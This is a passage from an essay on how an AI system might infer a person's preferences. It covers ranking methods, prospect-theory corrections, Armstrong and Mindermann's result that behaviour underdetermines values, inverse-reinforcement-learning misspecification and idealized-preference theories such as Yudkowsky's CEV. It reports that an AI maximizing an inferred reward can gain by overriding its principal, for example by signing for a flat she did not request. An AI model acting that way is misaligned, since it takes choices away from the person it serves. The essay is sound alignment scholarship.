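The first ranking wins, so the assistant rents the central flat. But if each preference had a strength of 2, the first three rankings would tie, each overruling a total strength of 2 and each with a different flat at the top. Her answers could not break the tie, so the designer would have to.

John Kemeny proposed this kind of rule in 1959 for combining the rankings of several people. The rule becomes hard to compute as the number of options grows, since 20 flats have more than two quintillion possible rankings.

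Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, adapt the idea to people who make choices without stating how strong their preferences are. For a given ranking, they count, for each choice, the available options that rank above the one the person picked. They average this count over all her choices. Their estimate of her preferences is the ranking with the lowest average, which they call the swaps index. If the ranking is A, B, C and she picks B from all three, that counts as one swap, while picking C counts as two. An older index by Houtman and Maks treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

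Suppose the assistant asks the flat-hunter about each pair 20 times. She picks A over B 13 times, B over C 12 times, and C over A 11 times. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 7 + 8 + 11 = 26 of her 60 choices, and the next best, C, A, B, contradicts 28. The estimate is therefore A, B, C, with a swaps index of 0.43. That is a poor fit, because a ranking picked in advance would contradict about half the choices of someone who chose by tossing a coin. When the index is high, Apesteguia and Ballester advise caution, such as drawing conclusions only about options where the contradictions are mild.

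The method provably recovers a person's true ranking if, for any two options, she picks the better one more often than the worse one across all the menus that contain both. Someone who follows the exponential error model or occasionally picks at random meets this condition, but someone who overlooks options may not. If the flat she would like best is on the fifth page of the listings, she will rarely choose it, and the method will rank it too low. The proof also assumes that she has one true ranking. Jim's adviser ranked meeting places differently each day, so the single ranking the method gave him would be wrong on most days.

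### Fitting scores to the judgements

A ranking is not enough for an assistant that has to weigh gambles. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, fit a number to each option by least squares. In the example, they would look for scores a, b and c that make

(a − b − 3)² + (b − c − 2)² + (c − a − 1)²

as small as possible. The fit has to remove the excess of 6, and the cheapest way is to take 2 from each judgement. That leaves a − b = 1, b − c = 0 and c − a = −1. The scores are ⅔ for A and −⅓ each for B and C, or any numbers with the same differences.

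| | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her judgements | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Part that the scores explain | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Circular part | 2 | 2 | 2 |

B and C tie, although she said she preferred B by €200 a month. Dropping the weakest judgement kept that preference, so the two methods disagree about the runner-up. They can also disagree about the winner. If she had preferred B to C by 8 instead of 2, dropping the weakest judgement would still rank the flats A, B, C. But the excess would be 12, so least squares would take 4 from each judgement, giving a − b = −1 and putting B, the large flat, first.

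Least squares is the better method if all her answers are slightly off, and dropping a judgement is better if she got one answer badly wrong. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimizing the absolute errors instead of their squares, which is less sensitive to a single bad answer. With a circle of three, however, that method doesn't give a unique result. Taking the whole excess from any one judgement produces the same total error as dividing it among them, and different divisions put different flats first.

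The table's split into two parts is a simple case of the Hodge decomposition, which Jiang and colleagues apply to rankings. The two parts' sums of squares add up to that of the original judgements. For her judgements the total is 14, of which the scores account for 2 and the circular part for 12, or 86%. If she had instead preferred A to C by 4, the circular part would be about 1% of the total. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the remainder left by the scores a "certificate of reliability", and say that when it is large there may be no reasonable ranking to find.

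With more options, the decomposition also shows where the inconsistency lies. Suppose someone's preferences run in circles among three similar flats, but she ranks all three far above a houseboat. The scores are then reliable for ruling out the houseboat but not for choosing a flat. If she has not compared every pair, her preferences may also form a circle of four or more options that contains no circle of three, and the method measures these larger circles separately. Jiang and colleagues wrote mainly about pooling many people's ratings, where circles can arise without any error, but they note that one person who judges by several criteria can face the same problem.

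### Keeping only the rankings that survive

Both methods rank every option, however contradictory the answers were. Others leave doubtful comparisons out of the ranking. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed the best-known of these in 2009. They rank one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever else is on the menu and however the choice is presented. If the flat-hunter picks the central flat on Monday from a list sorted by commuting time and the large one on Thursday from a list sorted by floor area, the two stay unranked against each other. Both still rank above the cheap flat if the flat-hunter never picks it when either of them is available.

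This rule needs varied data. If the assistant has seen only one choice from each pair, none of her choices contradicts another, so the rule accepts all three and returns the circle. The assistant can remove the circle by asking her to choose from all three flats at once. If she picks A, she has picked A when C was available, so the rule no longer ranks C above A. It still ranks A above B and B above C, but leaves A and C unranked against each other. If she picks B, the rule instead stops ranking A above B, and if she picks C, it stops ranking B above C.

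The rule also ignores how often she chose something, as Apesteguia and Ballester show with an example. Suppose that in 100 choices she picks A over B 49 times, B over C 49 times, B from all three flats once, and C over A once. The swaps method ranks the flats A, B, C and counts two mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks C above A, because she didn't pick A on either of the two occasions when both were available.

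Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, starts from a complete set of pairwise choices and tests each one against every third option. A preference for x over y survives unless some z conflicts with it, which happens in two cases:

- She finds z at least as good as x but not as good as y.
- She finds y at least as good as z but not x as good as z.

In the circle, each flat conflicts with the choice between the other two, so the method ranks none of the three above another. If we add a damp basement that loses to all three, the method ranks every flat above it, which is enough to rule the basement out.

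Nishimura proves that this is the only method that satisfies six conditions, including that it never ranks x above y unless she did and that it keeps any choice that is not part of a cycle. But the result applies only when she has compared every pair. If some comparisons are missing, no method satisfies all six, and Nishimura leaves that case open. An assistant usually faces this case, because it sees only a few of its principal's choices.

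The transitive core can be very cautious. For example, her choices between pairs of ten flats might all fit a ranking from first to tenth, except that she picks the tenth over the first. The ranking that overrules the fewest choices reverses only that one of the 45 and recommends the first flat. The transitive core keeps the order of the eight flats in the middle but drops every comparison involving the first or the tenth, so it cannot recommend the first flat, even though she picked it over eight of the other nine.

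The method does better with people who cannot notice small differences. Suppose three flats are worth 0, 2 and 4 to someone who notices only differences greater than 3. She calls the first two equal and the last two equal, but prefers the third to the first. The method ranks the second above the first because she prefers the third to the first but not to the second. It ranks the third above the second because she prefers the third, but not the second, to the first. Nishimura proves that, with enough options, the method recovers the whole order of the underlying utilities. It doesn't recover their sizes.

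An incomplete ranking again leads to a set of functions, as described earlier. When Nishimura applies the method to choices between sums of money at different dates, the result is a set of discount functions that must all agree for one option to rank above another. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018) extend the approach to gambles in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*. They look for the largest part of a person's preferences that is transitive, satisfies independence and is coherent with the rest. Someone who chooses as Allais expected would keep some of her rankings of gambles and lose others. Dubra and colleagues represent this kind of ranking by a set of utility functions, so an assistant that used it would also need one of the rules for acting on a set.

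The AI would still need to predict what she will do, and the surviving rankings may not help much with that. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) therefore describes a person by two rankings. One contains the comparisons she finds obvious, and is transitive but may be incomplete. The other contains her choice from every pair, and may contain circles. The two must be consistent with each other. For example, if it is obvious to her that the central flat is better at a lower rent, and she picks the central flat over the large one, she must also pick the cheaper central flat over the large one.

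### Correcting a cardinal utility

None of these methods corrects an answer about risk. The flat-hunter was indifferent between the large flat and an 80% chance of the central one, which gave the large flat a utility of 0.8. If she weights probabilities as Kahneman and Tversky's participants did, its utility is 0.61.

Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a fuller correction in 2001. They assume that prospect theory describes how people answer such questions, and that expected utility describes how people should choose. An analyst should therefore use prospect theory to work out the utilities, and then maximize their expected value. Their correction includes loss aversion as well as probability weighting. A person who compares a gamble with a sure thing may treat the sure thing as already hers, so that the worse outcome feels like a loss. With Kahneman and Tversky's estimates,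 in which losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, an answer of p corresponds to a utility of

w(p) / (w(p) + 2.25 × v(1 − p)),

where w is the weighting function for gains and v the one for losses. For an answer of 80%, this is 0.61 / (0.61 + 2.25 × 0.26), or about 0.51.

An analyst can measure a person's utilities by asking which probability makes a gamble as good as a sure thing, or which sure thing is as good as a given gamble. If the person maximizes expected utility, both questions should give the same utilities, but people's answers usually give different ones. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, the corrected utilities agreed, which supports the correction.

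That supports prospect theory as a description of the answers, but it does not show that the flat-hunter's caution is a mistake. Suppose the central flat has a 65% chance of coming through. By her own answer she should take the large flat, but an assistant using the corrected utility of 0.51 would gamble on the central flat. That gamble helps her only if weighting probabilities and disliking losses are errors she would want removed. Buchak defends one form of weighting as rational, and Nielsen and Rehbeck found no good evidence that people regard violations of independence as mistakes. The correction also uses average estimates, while McGranaghan and colleagues found large differences between individuals.

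### What behaviour cannot reveal

Every method so far assumes that a person mostly chooses what is good for her and sometimes gets it wrong. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer could learn this from her behaviour instead of assuming it.

They split her behaviour into a reward function R, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. As in the first section, the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. The observer therefore knows p(R), but not p or R separately.

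Many pairs still fit. The first section mentioned two rivals to the true pair, and the circle of flats shows how different they are.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly picks the flat with the higher reward, with certain slips | ⅔ for A, −⅓ for B and C | She has a favourite and makes mistakes |
| Mostly picks the flat with the lower reward, with the same slips | −⅔ for A, ⅓ for B and C | The central flat is the one she likes least |
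| Always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always makes a mistake |
| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and show that this does not help:

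1. A program for any pair that fits also gives us her behaviour, because we only need to add an instruction to run the planner on the reward.
2. A few more lines turn a program for her behaviour into one of the last three pairs in the table. For the third, the program gives an action a reward of 1 if she would take it and 0 otherwise.
3. So the last three pairs are at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits.
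4. The second pair is the first with the reward and the planner both reversed, which takes only a few more symbols.

The number of extra lines depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair is one symbol long. In any reasonable language, though, the additions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much longer than the trivial ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each bias is, such as how far an irrelevant number moves the price she would pay for wine. The fourth step does not depend on this conjecture, so simplicity doesn't distinguish her values from their opposite even if the conjecture is false.

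Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an AI does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. The principal's behaviour can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Asking her what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answers are part of her behaviour. A planner that makes her choose the opposite of what she wants can also make her say the opposite.

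### Assumptions and other evidence

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and suggest building a small set of them into the AI.

Some assumptions are easy to accept. Nobody seriously thinks that the flat-hunter pursues the opposite of what she wants, and if we assume that she usually picks the better of two very different flats, we can rule out the two pairs in the table in which she chooses the lower reward. If we also assume that she wants something and sometimes makes mistakes, only the first pair is left. These assumptions help much less in closer cases. They allow a utility of 0.8, 0.61 or 0.51 for the large flat, and they allow either winner when the least-squares scores and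 the least-overruled ranking disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements also differ on such questions, citing Slovic and Tversky's finding that participants disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem.

The other approach is to look at how a person decides as well as what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob has exactly the right two cards, but he is betting confidently. She stays in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, but staying in is sensible under both.

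If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see how she decides. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and stay in if it was above half, and the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and stay in if it was below half. But this works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no labelled variables. We could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but we would again have to assume something about her rationality to interpret what she did.

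Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, consider a person whose preferences may be circular. She picks each option with a probability proportional to the strength of her preference for it, which can depend on the other options. They assume that, roughly, improving an option never makes her less likely to pick it. They prove that someone with a fixed value for each option and a taste for randomizing could make the same choices with the same frequencies. So her choices alone are not enough to tell which kind of person she is.

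They suggest using decision times or brain activity as further evidence. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to identify circular choices that noise could not explain. Their method also assumes that strong preferences produce fast choices, but researchers can test this where the preference is not in doubt, for example by timing people who choose between €10 and €20.

### Wrong models of human error

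Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour usually assume the exponential error model, which always gives the highest reward to the option a person picks most often. The model therefore gets a person's preference wrong when he usually acts against it. If a man wants to stop eating sweets but buys them at the till nine times out of ten, the model infers that he wants the sweets, and further observations strengthen that inference.

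In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. In a 2024 paper, they measured the resulting errors and concluded that a very mild mistake in the model, such as a wrong estimate of how much a person discounts the future, can lead to a very large error in the reward.

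Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan (2023) were more hopeful. They too constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they identified conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Better models of people would then reliably give better estimates of what people want.

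The exponential model infers rewards from the ratio of two frequencies, so a small difference in behaviour can become a large difference in reward. If a rater picks a dangerous answer over a good one once in 1,000 comparisons, the model puts the rewards 6.9 apart. If she does so once in a million, it puts them 13.8 apart. The two rates differ by about a tenth of a percentage point, but the reward gap doubles. Mistaking one rate for the other matters little when the AI only has to pick the better answer, but it matters a great deal when the AI weighs that reward gap against others.

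An AI could learn a model of human error from data instead of assuming one. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with a flexible planner fitted to the behaviour of simulated people with systematic biases. This sometimes gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias did. However, the learned planner was only an approximation, and the resulting loss of accuracy outweighed the gain.

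Even a correct model may leave the reward partly undetermined. In late 2024, Skalse and Abate studied hyperbolic discounting, in which people are much more impatient about delays that start now than about the same delays later. Many psychologists think this describes people better than a constant discount rate. Skalse and Abate found that, in general, observing a person who discounts this way does not provide enough information to work out which course of action is best by her own preferences, even when the observer knows how she discounts.

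One response is to report every utility function that fits if we allow each of the flat-hunter's three judgements to be wrong by up to some limit. If the limit is below €200 a month, no values for the flats fit, because the errors in the three judgements must together remove an excess of €600. At exactly €200, only the least-squares scores fit. Up to €250, the central flat is at least as good as the others under every set of values that fits. At €300, some sets of values that fit put the cheap flat first.

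The assistant can therefore recommend the central flat only if it knows the size of her errors to within a narrow range. Her answers so far do not reveal that size, so the assistant has to learn it another way, for example by asking her the same questions again.

An assistant that settles on a reward also has to decide what to do when she acts against it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI maximizing the inferred reward of an irrational person can gain by overriding that person's decisions. The central flat has the highest least-squares score, so an assistant maximizing those scores would sign for it even if she asked for the cheap one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not yet capture the value of self-determination.

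### Armstrong's programme

In 2019 Armstrong set out a programme on the forum LessWrong for building a utility function from what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference is a comparison that a person makes in her own mind between two imagined situations, with everything else left in the background. The flat-hunter imagines lying awake beside a main road, then imagines a quiet night, and prefers the second. She isn't thinking about rent or commuting at all. The programme works roughly as follows:

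1. Collect her partial preferences, including those she would form if someone asked her a short hypothetical question.
2. Extend each one to whole situations, which requires working out what the things she imagined correspond to in the world.
3. Put the results on a common scale, give each a weight and add them up.
4. Adjust the result to fit her preferences about her own preferences, such as a wish to care less about what her friends think of her address.

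This approach avoids the theorem by using more than behaviour. It looks for preferences in her thoughts, and assumes that when she imagines something and judges it good, her judgement counts in that thing's favour. Finding these thoughts in a real brain raises the same problem as Alice's unlabelled variables, and nobody has carried out the programme for a real person.

The third step also involves choices that her preferences may not determine. Suppose she gives floor area a weight of 55% and commuting time a weight of 45%, and the assistant scales each so that the best flat on the list scores 1 and the worst 0. With only the central and large flats listed, the large flat scores 0.55 and the central one 0.45. Then the letting agent adds a tiny room with a commuting time between theirs. The central flat's floor area is halfway between those of the tiny room and the large flat, so its score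 for floor area rises from 0 to 0.5 and its total rises to 0.725. Listing a room she would never rent has changed which flat the assistant chooses. A fixed scale would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how many minutes of commuting are worth a square metre, and her partial preferences may not determine that.

Armstrong accepts that many such choices have no uniquely correct answer. He wants to settle as many of them as possible using her preferences about her own preferences, and the rest using default rules. He aims for a utility function that is adequate and avoids disasters. But those higher-level preferences can conflict too. She may want the assistant to respect her strongest feelings and also wish she felt less strongly about noise. The weight the assistant gives to a quiet street can then depend on which of the two it applies first.

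## What the person would want after reflection

Armstrong's programme uses a person's wishes about her own preferences to settle conflicts among those preferences. In an older tradition, the question is what she would prefer if she had the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and had time to think. If a utility function can represent those preferences, that function is her idealized utility, and it could replace her actual utility as the target for an AI.

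The case for idealizing desires and attitudes starts from ordinary mistakes. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. If her present desire determines what is good for her, the marriage is good for her. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) argues similarly that if disapproving of something is enough to make it wrong for you, you can never be mistaken and have no reason to reflect.

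### Four procedures

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's true preferences from the ones they show, which may rest on false beliefs or careless thinking. True preferences are those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible, and was in a state of mind that helps people choose rationally. Harsanyi wanted to add up true preferences across people, leaving out antisocial ones such as envy and malice.

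The philosopher Richard Brandt described in more detail how a person might get there. In a 1979 book he called his method "cognitive psychotherapy", though it is not a form of treatment. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, it works like this:

1. Take something the person wants for its own sake, and set aside any thoughts about its consequences.
2. Have her picture the relevant facts repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time.
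3. Keep out every influence except facts and logic, including an adviser's prestige, value-laden language, rewards, punishments and relaxation techniques.
4. If the desire would fade, it is irrational. If it would survive, it is rational.

Brandt proposed to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire. He accepted that some desires, learned early in life, may resist any amount of information and therefore count as rational. Sennett objects that, on this view, a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger has a rational desire to eat.

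In 1986 Peter Railton changed the question from what a person would want if fully informed to what his fully informed self would want his actual self to want. The informed self has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows why the change helps. An uneducated labourer's informed self may have learned mathematics and love proving theorems, but that does not make proving theorems good for the labourer. An informed self who acts as an adviser can take the difference between them into account.

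However, the informed self needs a standard for advising the actual self. Shemmer points out that an informed self might want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, which would show only a perverse wish to see the actual self suffer. Stipulating that the adviser is benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which the theory is supposed to define. Shemmer instead requires that the advice be reasonable and that the adviser could in principle justify it to the actual person, or at least to someone that person has good reason to trust.

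Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, wrote a procedure for a future superintelligent AI to carry out. His simplest case is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B. The full procedure covers all of humankind:

1. Work out what each person would want if they knew more and could think faster and better.
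2. Change them in the ways they wish to change. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the murder is not part of his volition.
3. Work out how people would develop together, since nobody grows up alone.
4. Act on the wishes that are predictable and on which people strongly agree.
5. Apply the method to itself, by leaving out desires that people would not want it to count and replacing it if they would want a different method.

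Yudkowsky names three ways in which the result can be unreliable. "Spread" means that the person's wish is unpredictable, "muddle" that it contradicts itself, and "distance" that it would be hard to explain to her as she is now. He wants all three to weaken the case for action faster than the case for restraint. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand, that may be no reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the uncertainty is too great, the AI should ask a programmer, wait or shut itself down. (In the same paper he doubts whether the first version should contain all these rules, because they could make it too hard to replace.)

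### Learning the same facts by different routes

All four procedures refer to *the* preferences a person would have, which assumes that only one set is possible. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that the same facts can be vividly represented in many ways, which may affect a person differently. For example, a novel about a teacher and a film of a school day can both be accurate, and neither is the ideal representation.

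The order in which a person learns the facts may matter too, because what she learns first can change how she reacts to the rest. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices such as a religious or a secular life, in which the person's loves and hates would depend on the path she took. Shemmer describes a similar case, in which a man's informed self converts to a religion. The facts permit the conversion but do not require it, so another informed version of the same man could remain an unbeliever without making a mistake.

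Suppose the woman with two job offers spends a week at the school and a week at the law firm before deciding. We can set the utility of her favourite job at 1 and of unemployment at 0. The firm wants an answer now. If she turns the firm down to wait for the teaching job, she has a 70% chance of getting it and will otherwise be out of work.

| Order of the two weeks | Teaching | Law | Value of waiting | What she would want |
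|---|---|---|---|---|
| School first | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Wait for the teaching job |
| Law firm first | 0.6 | 1 | 0.42 | Take the law job |

In the first case she grew attached to her pupils, and the firm seemed cold afterwards. In the second she enjoyed the arguments at the firm, and the classroom then seemed slow. Either way she ends up with the same facts and with complete, transitive and cardinal preferences, but an assistant matching her idealized utility would have to do opposite things in the two cases.

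Agreement on the ranking would not be enough either. If she had alternated days, she might have given teaching 1 and law 0.8. Her ranking would then be the same as when the school comes first, but she would want the assistant to accept the law job, because 0.8 is more than 0.7.

She might also realize that the order determined the result, and see no reason to trust one order over the other. Her considered preferences would then be only those that both rows share. She would prefer either job to being out of work, but could not rank teaching against law. Reflection would leave her with a set of two utility functions, so the assistant would again need a rule for acting on a set.

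Such differences might disappear with enough information. Ariely and colleagues' auctions and Dohmen and Gerasimou's repeated menus cannot show whether they do, because they gave people practice but few new facts. A better test would give two groups the same facts in opposite orders and compare their preferences some months later.

### Comparing lives from the inside

In the job example she can at least try both options, but for larger choices this may be impossible. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach was unworkable, though he later defended idealization. A fully informed person would have to know what each possible life is like to live. *Against Utilitarianism*, a summary of his paper on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two ways such a person might find out.

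If she lived the lives one after another and remembered them all, she could never have some experiences as a newcomer would. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss, which someone who remembers many kisses can no longer have. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next, each would be fresh. But each would also produce its own judgement, shaped by the tastes she had in that life, and something would have to weigh those judgements against one another.

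Rosati raises a related problem, which Norlin's 1995 review of her paper illustrates with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Rosati argues that a person who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

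Others have tried to make the task easier. *Against Utilitarianism* reports that Anton Tupa argues one can judge a life without taking up its point of view, and that Stephen Campbell would compare lives in pairs and accept some imprecision, as we do when we compare flavours of ice cream. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything the person is capable of knowing. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* drops the idea that preferences between two lives determine which is better, and considers only how the person would feel about each life while living it. But if she would love teaching as a teacher and law as a lawyer, an assistant still has to compare those feelings.

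One commenter on the LessWrong summary accepts the disagreement and says that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others another, the two lives are incomparable for her. That seems the most natural reply, but it means giving up the single utility function. The objection matters much less for smaller decisions like that of the flat-hunter, who could spend a night in each of the three flats without becoming a different person.

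### Why the wish should count

Even if the procedure has one result, the actual person may ask why she should care about it. David Enoch raised a version of this question in *Why Idealize?* (2005). It makes sense to check a watch's battery before relying on the watch, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and checking the battery would be pointless. Similarly, Enoch argues, someone who thinks that a person's desires *make* things good for her has no reason to improve those desires first. If he improves them to get better answers, he must already think that the right answers don't depend on desires.

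Sobel replies that people who want something because they have a false picture of it do not, in a sense, want the thing itself. An ice-cream company that wants to know which flavour someone likes best will let her cleanse her palate between tastes and vary the order. It does this to give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and it need not believe she ought to like a particular one. Enoch concedes that his objection does not refute theorists who openly propose to revise our ordinary notion of value.

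The reply works, but it justifies correcting only her understanding of the options. If the flat-hunter has slept in all three flats and knows exactly what each is like, but her preferences are still circular, she has no misunderstanding left to correct. Sobel's argument then gives an assistant no reason to remove the circularity, let alone to rank options she cannot compare or to change her attitude to risk.

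Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions, one about motivation and one about knowledge. These can conflict, because an adviser who knows much more than the person may also care about different things. To understand how much a tactless woman hurts her friends, her adviser would need empathy. If the woman has none, she may be indifferent to what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether real people would care. Sobel is less worried, and notes that we happily ask local people which restaurants are good before we have formed the desires their answers will give us.

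The less a person is idealized, the more her idealized adviser resembles her. On Sobel's account, the philosopher Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she imagine the options accurately. Donald Hubin counts only what she already wants for its own sake, and if getting something disappoints her, he takes that as a sign that she never wanted it in that way. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, helpers should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. But he would not extend this rule to a machine that can grant any wish, since he sees little moral difference between using such a machine to murder someone and shooting them.

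Under the weak version, an assistant corrects only what the principal recognizes as an error once she sees it. Her agreement largely explains why the result should bind her. Judging by Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, this would remove many circular preferences but rarely produce a cardinal utility. What she recognizes as an error also depends on who explains it to her. A skilled persuader might get her to call almost any choice a mistake, so the procedure would also have to limit what the assistant may say.

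### An inner rational agent

In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized what they call preference purification, in which many behavioural economists attribute inconsistent choices to error and try to recover the consistent preferences underneath. Bleichrodt and colleagues do this when they use prospect theory to correct people's answers about risk. Infante and colleagues argue that this approach assumes each person has an inner rational agent with coherent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts how those preferences are expressed. They see no psychological evidence for such an agent.

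Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, who takes cake in a cafeteria if cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if fruit is. A purifier, who tries to recover people's true preferences by correcting their errors, will ask which he really prefers. Infante and colleagues imagine someone with Joe's feelings who also has perfect information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control. Seeing the cake at the front may still make this person want it more. Because this person has made no error, better reasoning would not remove the effect of the display, and there may be no true ranking of cake and fruit to recover.

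The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended purification in a reply the same year. He argued that one can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. If a man drinks petrol because he mistakes it for gin, we need no theory of his inner self to say that he did not prefer petrol. Hausman had argued earlier, with Michael McPherson, that preferences are evidence of what is good for people, but good evidence only when people are well informed and judge well. On that view, correcting preferences is like discarding unreliable evidence.

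Hausman's answer is convincing for errors like the one in the petrol example, which we can identify one at a time. But it does not show that a person has a utility function for an AI to match, as the utility-equivalence definition requires. If we don't assume an underlying coherent agent, we have no guarantee that the preferences left after the corrections will be coherent. And if preferences are only evidence of a person's good, then an AI should aim at her good and use her utility function at most to estimate it.

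### Whether reflection must end in a utility function

*What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a forum post, calls it a hypothesis that a person's values would converge to some utility function given enough time and resources to reflect. Yudkowsky says that "human psychology doesn't run on utility functions" and does not start from that hypothesis. His terms "spread" and "muddle" allow for a result that has no single value or contradicts itself.

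A commenter on the post defends the hypothesis by arguing that values people endorse on reflection should be coherent, because the standard arguments for expected utility apply to them, but allows that one might find those arguments lacking. The woman would presumably hear these arguments during her reflection and decide for herself. The money pump argument might persuade her to give up circular preferences, but it gives her much less reason to rank teaching against law. And if she agrees with Buchak that it is rational to give extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes, she may end up with a complete and transitive ranking of gambles that no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents.

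We could count her reflection as finished only when her preferences satisfy all the axioms. That would guarantee a utility function, but only because the designer required coherence. If she is still torn after hearing every argument, the procedure would make her choose, much as a forced-choice experiment does.

### A counterfactual target

Under a definition with an idealized target, an AI is aligned when its utility function is equivalent to the one the principal would have after a given procedure. The principal could again be the man who keeps buying the sweets he wants to give up.

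| Procedure | What an aligned assistant would aim at |
|---|---|
| None (his usual choices) | Sweets |
| Brandt's | If the craving survives every fact about sugar, it counts as rational, and so may his wish to stop |
| Railton's | Whatever his informed self would want him to want, probably fewer sweets |
| Yudkowsky's | What he would want if he were more the person he wishes he were, so probably no sweets |
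| Correcting only errors he recognizes | No sweets if he calls his purchases mistakes, sweets if he does not |

His brain and his behaviour are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the choice of procedure. A designer would have to specify the date reflection starts, which facts to present and in what order, which desires may change, and when to stop. They would also have to specify what the AI should do if different runs of the procedure disagree.

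Predictions about what a person would want after long reflection are also harder to check. If an assistant predicts that the flat-hunter would dislike the cheap flat once she had heard the traffic, she can spend a night there and find out. Nobody can test a prediction about what she would want after a thousand years of thought, and she might not understand the answer.

We might let her choose the procedure herself, as Yudkowsky intends when he has the method rewrite itself. But working out which procedure she would choose already requires a procedure. He thinks all reasonable starting points might lead to essentially the same result, or might lead to different results, each endorsed by its own standards.

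## Proposals to change or drop the definition, and the defence of it

Defenders of the utility-equivalence definition can accept most of the evidence so far and reply that a utility function is a model of a person, which only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* calls this the "human utility hypothesis" and separates it from the claim that long reflection would give people a utility function. Someone's preferences could stay circular and incomplete for life, and a utility function might still be the most useful description of them.

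The defence has some support for ordinary choices. In the Dutch experiment by Choi and colleagues, the average participant made most choices in line with a single utility function. Even *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a criticism of the approach, accepts that people buying groceries or planning a trip are usually willing to trade quality against cost and time against comfort.

A commenter on the forum post adds that no assistant can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences, so replacing them with a consistent approximation loses little. That leaves open which approximation to use. Another commenter says he loves his children and likes chocolate, but is sometimes so annoyed with his children that he doesn't want them around, while his liking for chocolate hardly varies. If he chooses chocolate over none 99% of the time and his children's company over being alone 80% of the time, the exponential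 error model gives a reward gap of 4.6 for chocolate and 1.4 for the children. He wants an AI to put the children first but doesn't know how to turn that into a general rule.

### Small errors and wide searches

Suppose the flat-hunter really does have a single utility function, which is the best case for the defence. The assistant has watched her choose among flats of 40 to 70 square metres with commutes of 10 to 40 minutes. It models the value of a flat as

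s − t,

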